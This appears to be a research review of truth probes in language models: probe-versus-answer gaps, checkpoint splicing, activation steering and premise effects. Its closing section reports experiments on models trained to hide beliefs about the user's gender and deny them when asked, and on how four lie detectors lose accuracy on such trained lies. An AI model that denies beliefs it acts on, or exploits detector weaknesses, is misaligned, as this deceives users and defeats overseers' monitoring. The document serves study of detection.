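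Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They invented names to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with a procedure that let them abstain. Probes trained to recognise the invented statements as a third category did much better.

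The activations therefore differ between claims about invented things and ordinary true or false claims. But a probe could separate them by detecting unfamiliar names, even if the model does not represent that it lacks evidence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the direction separating true statements from all others was not the reverse of the one separating false statements from all others. But the directions would not be reversed even if truth and falsehood were represented as exact opposites. Suppose that true statements lie at t, false ones at −t and the rest at n, where t and n are perpendicular and equally long. The difference between the true statements and the average of the other two groups is 1.5t − 0.5n. For false statements it is −1.5t − 0.5n. The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.8 rather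 than −1 only because of the third group.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements about fiction, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. They retrained probes on 21 models with either the invented or the fictional statements relabelled as true, then measured what share of real truths a probe had accepted before retraining but rejected afterwards. The median was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

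Real truths thus remain easy to recognise when the boundary of "true" moves. This would also happen if claims that are neither true nor false lay between the true and false ones on a single line, so it does not require a separate direction for them. The models' answers were much less stable. When asked after 100 statements about invented cities, models stopped calling about half of the real truths about cities true, compared with 27% after fictional statements.

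One could adapt CCS to such claims by requiring the two scores in a pair to sum to at most one, so that a probe could reject both. But a probe that scored everything 0 would then meet the condition. So would a probe for whether a claim is both true and commonly believed. The original condition can rule out this second probe on misconceptions, because the probe would score both a misconception and its negation 0.

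## Do models use the truth they represent when they answer?

Even if a probe finds a direction that tracks truth in statements with and without "not", the model may not use that direction when it answers. This affects how to interpret cases where the probe and the model's answer disagree.

The main reason to want a probe is that a model's answers can differ from what it represents. If they always matched, people could simply ask the model. But a false answer is a lie only if the model's representation of the truth affects its behaviour. If nothing later in the network uses that representation, the answer is an ordinary mistake.

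### Perfect probes and poor answers

Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The test used 748 pairs of negated city statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The prompt asked whether a statement was true or false. The model's score for the statement was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", averaged over both orders of the two options.

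The study reports sensitivity, or d′, a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z(x) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share x of a normal distribution lies. If the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives 1 and 0.24 gives −1. A perfect AUROC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it, and the highest possible d′ for 748 pairs is 4.54.

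| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, and perfectly or nearly so after post-training. The answers of the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models also separated them perfectly, but the AUROC was only 0.71 for the OLMo 2 base model's answers and 0.27 for the Apertus base model's, so Apertus tended to score false statements above true ones. The Gemma base models' results are less reliable because these models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on "True" and "False" combined.

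The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models judged affirmative city statements almost perfectly, so they did not lack the facts. Putting the statement before the question made their answers to negated statements even worse, with a d′ of −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning fixed the answers with either prompt.

### Had the base models combined "not" with the fact?

Laubrock concludes that all the models had combined the fact with the negation, but that some did not use the result. The perfect probe scores do not establish this. Laubrock trained and tested those probes only on negated statements, so they could have scored perfectly by detecting whether the terms in a statement are associated and giving the opposite answer.

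The correct answers show that the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had combined the two. OLMo 2 must have done so at least partly, because a model that ignored "not" could not order affirmative statements almost perfectly and also do better than chance on negated ones. It is less clear whether the Apertus base model did. Its answers were inverted, and so was a probe trained on affirmative statements, as we would expect if the model mostly represented association.

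That probe was also inverted in the OLMo 2 base model, but the inversion was incomplete in both models. If the activations had contained association and "not" only as separate features, the probe's AUROC on negated statements should have been close to 0. It was 0.18 in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus, so "not" changed something, though it may only have weakened the association. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements would be a better test of the Apertus base model, but Laubrock does not report one.

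### Locating the repair

Both developers released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The base and fine-tuned checkpoints share a design and starting weights, so Laubrock could join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. Both models have 32 layers. The table gives the d′ of the answers on 300 pairs, where the maximum d′ is 4.15.

| Layers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
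|---|---|---|
| All from the base model | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| All from the fine-tuned model | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| First 8 from the base model, the rest fine-tuned | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| First 16 from the base model, the rest fine-tuned | 0.38 | −0.94 |

The repair therefore depends mainly on layers 9 to 16, roughly where studies of how models process "not" found that the word takes effect. In Apertus, combining the first 12 fine-tuned layers with the base model's upper 20 was enough for perfect answers, so those upper layers could produce the right answer once they received suitable activations.

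Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints at particular tokens and layers, and measured how much of the improvement each swap carried over. In OLMo 2, most of the improvement first appeared at the statement's own tokens. Replacing only the base model's activations there at layer 12 with the fine-tuned model's gave the base model 82% of the improvement. By layer 16, the improvement had moved to the tokens after the statement, which contain the request for a one-word answer. In Apertus, the statement's own tokens never carried more than 23%, whereas the tokens after it carried 96% by layer 10.

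In OLMo 2, fine-tuning mostly changed how the model represented a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the improved representation. This also held when the statement came before the question, so the change did not depend on the model having seen the task first. The base model's problem was more in how it represented the statement than in how it used that representation. Apertus fits better with a model misreading its representation, but activations after the statement already contain whatever information those tokens gathered from it in lower layers. A swap shows where the checkpoints differ at a given layer, but the computation that caused the difference may have happened earlier.

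In the 4B Gemma model, inserting the post-trained model's statement activations into the base model barely helped it, but inserting the base model's statement activations into the post-trained model almost eliminated the repair. In the 12B Gemma model, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% of the repair a third of the way through the network. In all four models, the repair was at the tokens after the statement from about the middle of the network onwards.

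Fine-tuning can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Post-training lowered d′, a measure of how well the models told the two apart, by 0.34 on average, although probes could still detect authorship. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus included thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but a search found none to judge authorship.

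Laubrock tested the role of training data by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news articles when fine-tuning OLMo 2. The model's answers became almost perfect on new articles, but d′ fell to −0.58, worse than chance, on chat messages, where the signs of AI writing were different. A probe trained on the chat messages still separated AI-written from human-written ones about as well as before. A few thousand examples can therefore determine whether a model's answers match what a probe can read, and even correct examples can make its answers worse than chance on another kind of text.

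### Gaps that come from a misplaced threshold

A model can also rank statements correctly but put the boundary between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that this explains most of the gap between probes and answers in their experiments. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions contained a single change that made them invalid.

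A probe tested on logical structures missing from its training data had an AUROC of 0.96. The model's output probabilities also contained most of this information, as the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89. But the model always scored "YES" higher, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Moving the cut-off from zero to a single value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because they moved the average difference close to zero and largely preserved the ranking of the conclusions.

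In the 4B and 8B versions, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the output scores, so a probe would have added very little for anyone with access to the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing probes with the output scores as well as with the final answers.

Their probe partly detected plausibility. A probe on the small model still scored 0.82 without the premises, and 0.93 on conclusions changed by adding a negation. Its score fell to 0.59 when the invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, while the probe with premises scored 0.92. The good results on negated conclusions are therefore weaker evidence of logical inference than the results on swapped roles.

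A misplaced cut-off cannot explain why a model scores true statements lower than false ones. Suppose a model gives true statements a score of −2 and false ones −4, and answers "True" only above zero. It always answers "False", but moving the cut-off to −3 makes every answer correct. If true statements instead score −4 and false ones −2, no cut-off gets more than half of them right. In the Apertus base model, true negated statements scored 0.31 lower on average than false ones.

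Both problems can occur together. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to almost every negated statement, so their thresholds were misplaced too. But with a d′ of 0.80, OLMo 2 would reach an accuracy of only about 66% even with the best threshold, if its scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Reversing the Apertus base model's scores would help with negated statements but ruin its answers to affirmative ones, so the correction would have to depend on whether the sentence contains a negation, as it would for a probe trained only on affirmative statements.

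Villuri and colleagues found inversions that their account does not explain either. When they told the 4B model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the AUROC of its output scores fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but gave them the wrong letters. Adjusting the threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

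### Changing activations along a truth direction

Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to show that it uses a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled examples, then a statement about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", followed by "This statement is:". They added a truth direction to the activations around the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false training statements would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

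They measured the result with D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE":

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The formula for the opposite change swaps "true" and "false". The table gives results for directions trained on city statements and on the text with likely or unlikely endings.

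| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
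| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Some of these directions changed the answers almost completely, so the models use something that lies along them. But a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's answers. The three kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects in the 13B model differed greatly. Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to the training data, for instance, made probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of the difference-of-averages direction on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

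According to the two-direction account, when negated city statements are added, the difference of averages points along the general truth direction t_G. The effect rose slightly in both models, so t_G seems to be enough to change their answers.

The likely-text result complicates this, because adding a direction from text that makes no factual claims shifted both models' answers on false statements towards "TRUE", with an effect of about 0.7, although probes trained on that text were poor at detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability almost coincide on affirmative Spanish statements, the only kind on which they tested the interventions. Adding the same directions to negated statements would be more informative. If a direction represents truth in the model, adding it should push the answer towards "TRUE" with or without "not". If it represents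 a link between the two words in the statement, adding it should push the answer towards "FALSE" when the statement is negated.

Laubrock shifted activations on negated statements at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Shifting them along the direction that separates true from false changed the answers as expected in the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus models, but had no clear effect in the base models. Laubrock points out that this is weak evidence, because the activation at that position already largely determines the answer. When the model answers accurately, shifting activations there along any direction that separates true from false statements will tend to change the answer.

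### Do truth readings respond to other statements?

If a model reasons with what it takes to be true, whether it treats a claim as true should depend on the other claims in the text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by placing premises, each labelled "correct" or "incorrect", before a hypothesis. A supporting premise should raise the probability a probe assigns to the hypothesis, a contradicting one should lower it, and an irrelevant sentence should leave it unchanged.

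EntailmentBank covers school science, and SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. The table gives average probabilities from the most accurate logistic regression probes for Llama-2-7B. The probes' training text included premises. Without premises, the average was about 0.5 on both datasets.

| Dataset | Hypothesis | Premises called correct | Premises called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
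| EntailmentBank | supported by the premises | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| EntailmentBank | contradicted by the premises | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| SNLI | supported by the premise | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SNLI | contradicted by the premise | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The probes responded in the right direction when the prompt called the premises correct. On SNLI, calling the premise incorrect made little difference. Ignoring the word "incorrect" could be reasonable for a science fact that the model already represents as true, but the model has no independent information about the picture that an SNLI premise describes. If the prompt says it is incorrect that four children are playing in water, the claim that the children are wet should lose most of its support. Part of the high score may come from a known flaw in SNLI, which is that the wording of a hypothesis often gives away its label. But the model's own answers showed the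 same problem. For supported hypotheses, the average probability was 0.57 with the premise called correct and 0.58 with it called incorrect.

Irrelevant text also affected the readings. For probes trained without premises, random characters or an unrelated sentence often changed the probability about as much as a relevant premise did. On EntailmentBank, training with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that of a relevant premise for the most accurate logistic regression probe. A change in a truth reading during a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its assessment of the claim.

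Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions in its inferences. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations of supporting premises towards "false" and read the hypothesis along the same direction. The probability of supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of contradicted ones rose. The model's representation of one statement's truth therefore has some effect on its representation of another's, which goes beyond the effect on answers that Marks and Tegmark found. But the change was modest, so premises probably also influence in other ways how the model represents the hypothesis.

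Instruction tuning made the readings in OLMo-7B's later layers depend more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuned models are more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with the model's own assessment. This could be a problem for lie detection, because a model that has told a lie might represent later claims as if the lie were true.

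### What this means for lie detection

Testing a lie detector requires a model that says one thing while representing another as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found limited evidence that most existing models trained to lie do this. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now represent the sky as green, or it might have learned to produce the sentence automatically.

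Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours that appear in their written reasoning but that they deny when asked. One model has a hidden belief that the user is female, but says it has no information about the user's gender. A counterpart has the hidden belief that the user is male. To check that the models use these beliefs, the researchers gave them tasks outside their training, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The versions of these two models built on the newer of two base models applied the trained gender in 78% of such cases.

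They tested four detectors:

- **Chain-of-thought judge:** another language model reads the reasoning and the reply, and rates how likely it is that the model lied.
- **Apollo probe:** a probe reads activations across the reply, after training on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a probe reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to "did you lie in the last message?" Its training data include honest replies, lies that the model then admits and lies that it then denies.
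- **Unrelated-questions classifier:** a classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. This test covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and rank correlations between accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The three detectors that do not use the models' reasoning did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5.

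| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge reached 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

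A misplaced threshold accounts for part of the drop. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes ranked trained lies equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75, so the difference in their accuracy comes largely from their thresholds. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies. A better threshold would improve the Apollo probe's accuracy, but both probes' AUROCs had also fallen, which means they had become worse at telling lies from honest replies.

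The drop seems to have different causes for different detectors. When Cooney and colleagues prompted models to keep the same secret about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still close to chance, so this kind of lie is hard for them to detect even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure. These results come from two closely related base models, and nobody had trained the models to evade the detectors.

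CCS requires the scores of a claim and its negation to sum to one, but none of the four detectors does. The judge needs reasoning that reveals the lie, and the unrelated-questions classifier needs only a pattern in the output probabilities. The two probes learn from labelled examples of honesty and deception, so they could work by detecting an intention to deceive, even if the model has no general representation of truth. For that to work, the signal must be similar whether the model asserts a falsehood or denies a truth.

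The fall in performance on trained lies is therefore little evidence about whether models handle logic systematically. Researchers could test this more directly with the same models. They could give the model that hides its belief that the user is female the statements "The user is female" and "The user is not female", then apply a truth probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements. If the model represents its hidden belief along the general truth direction, the first statement should score high and the second low. Similar scores would suggest that the probe cannot detect the belief, even though the model uses it when translating into French.
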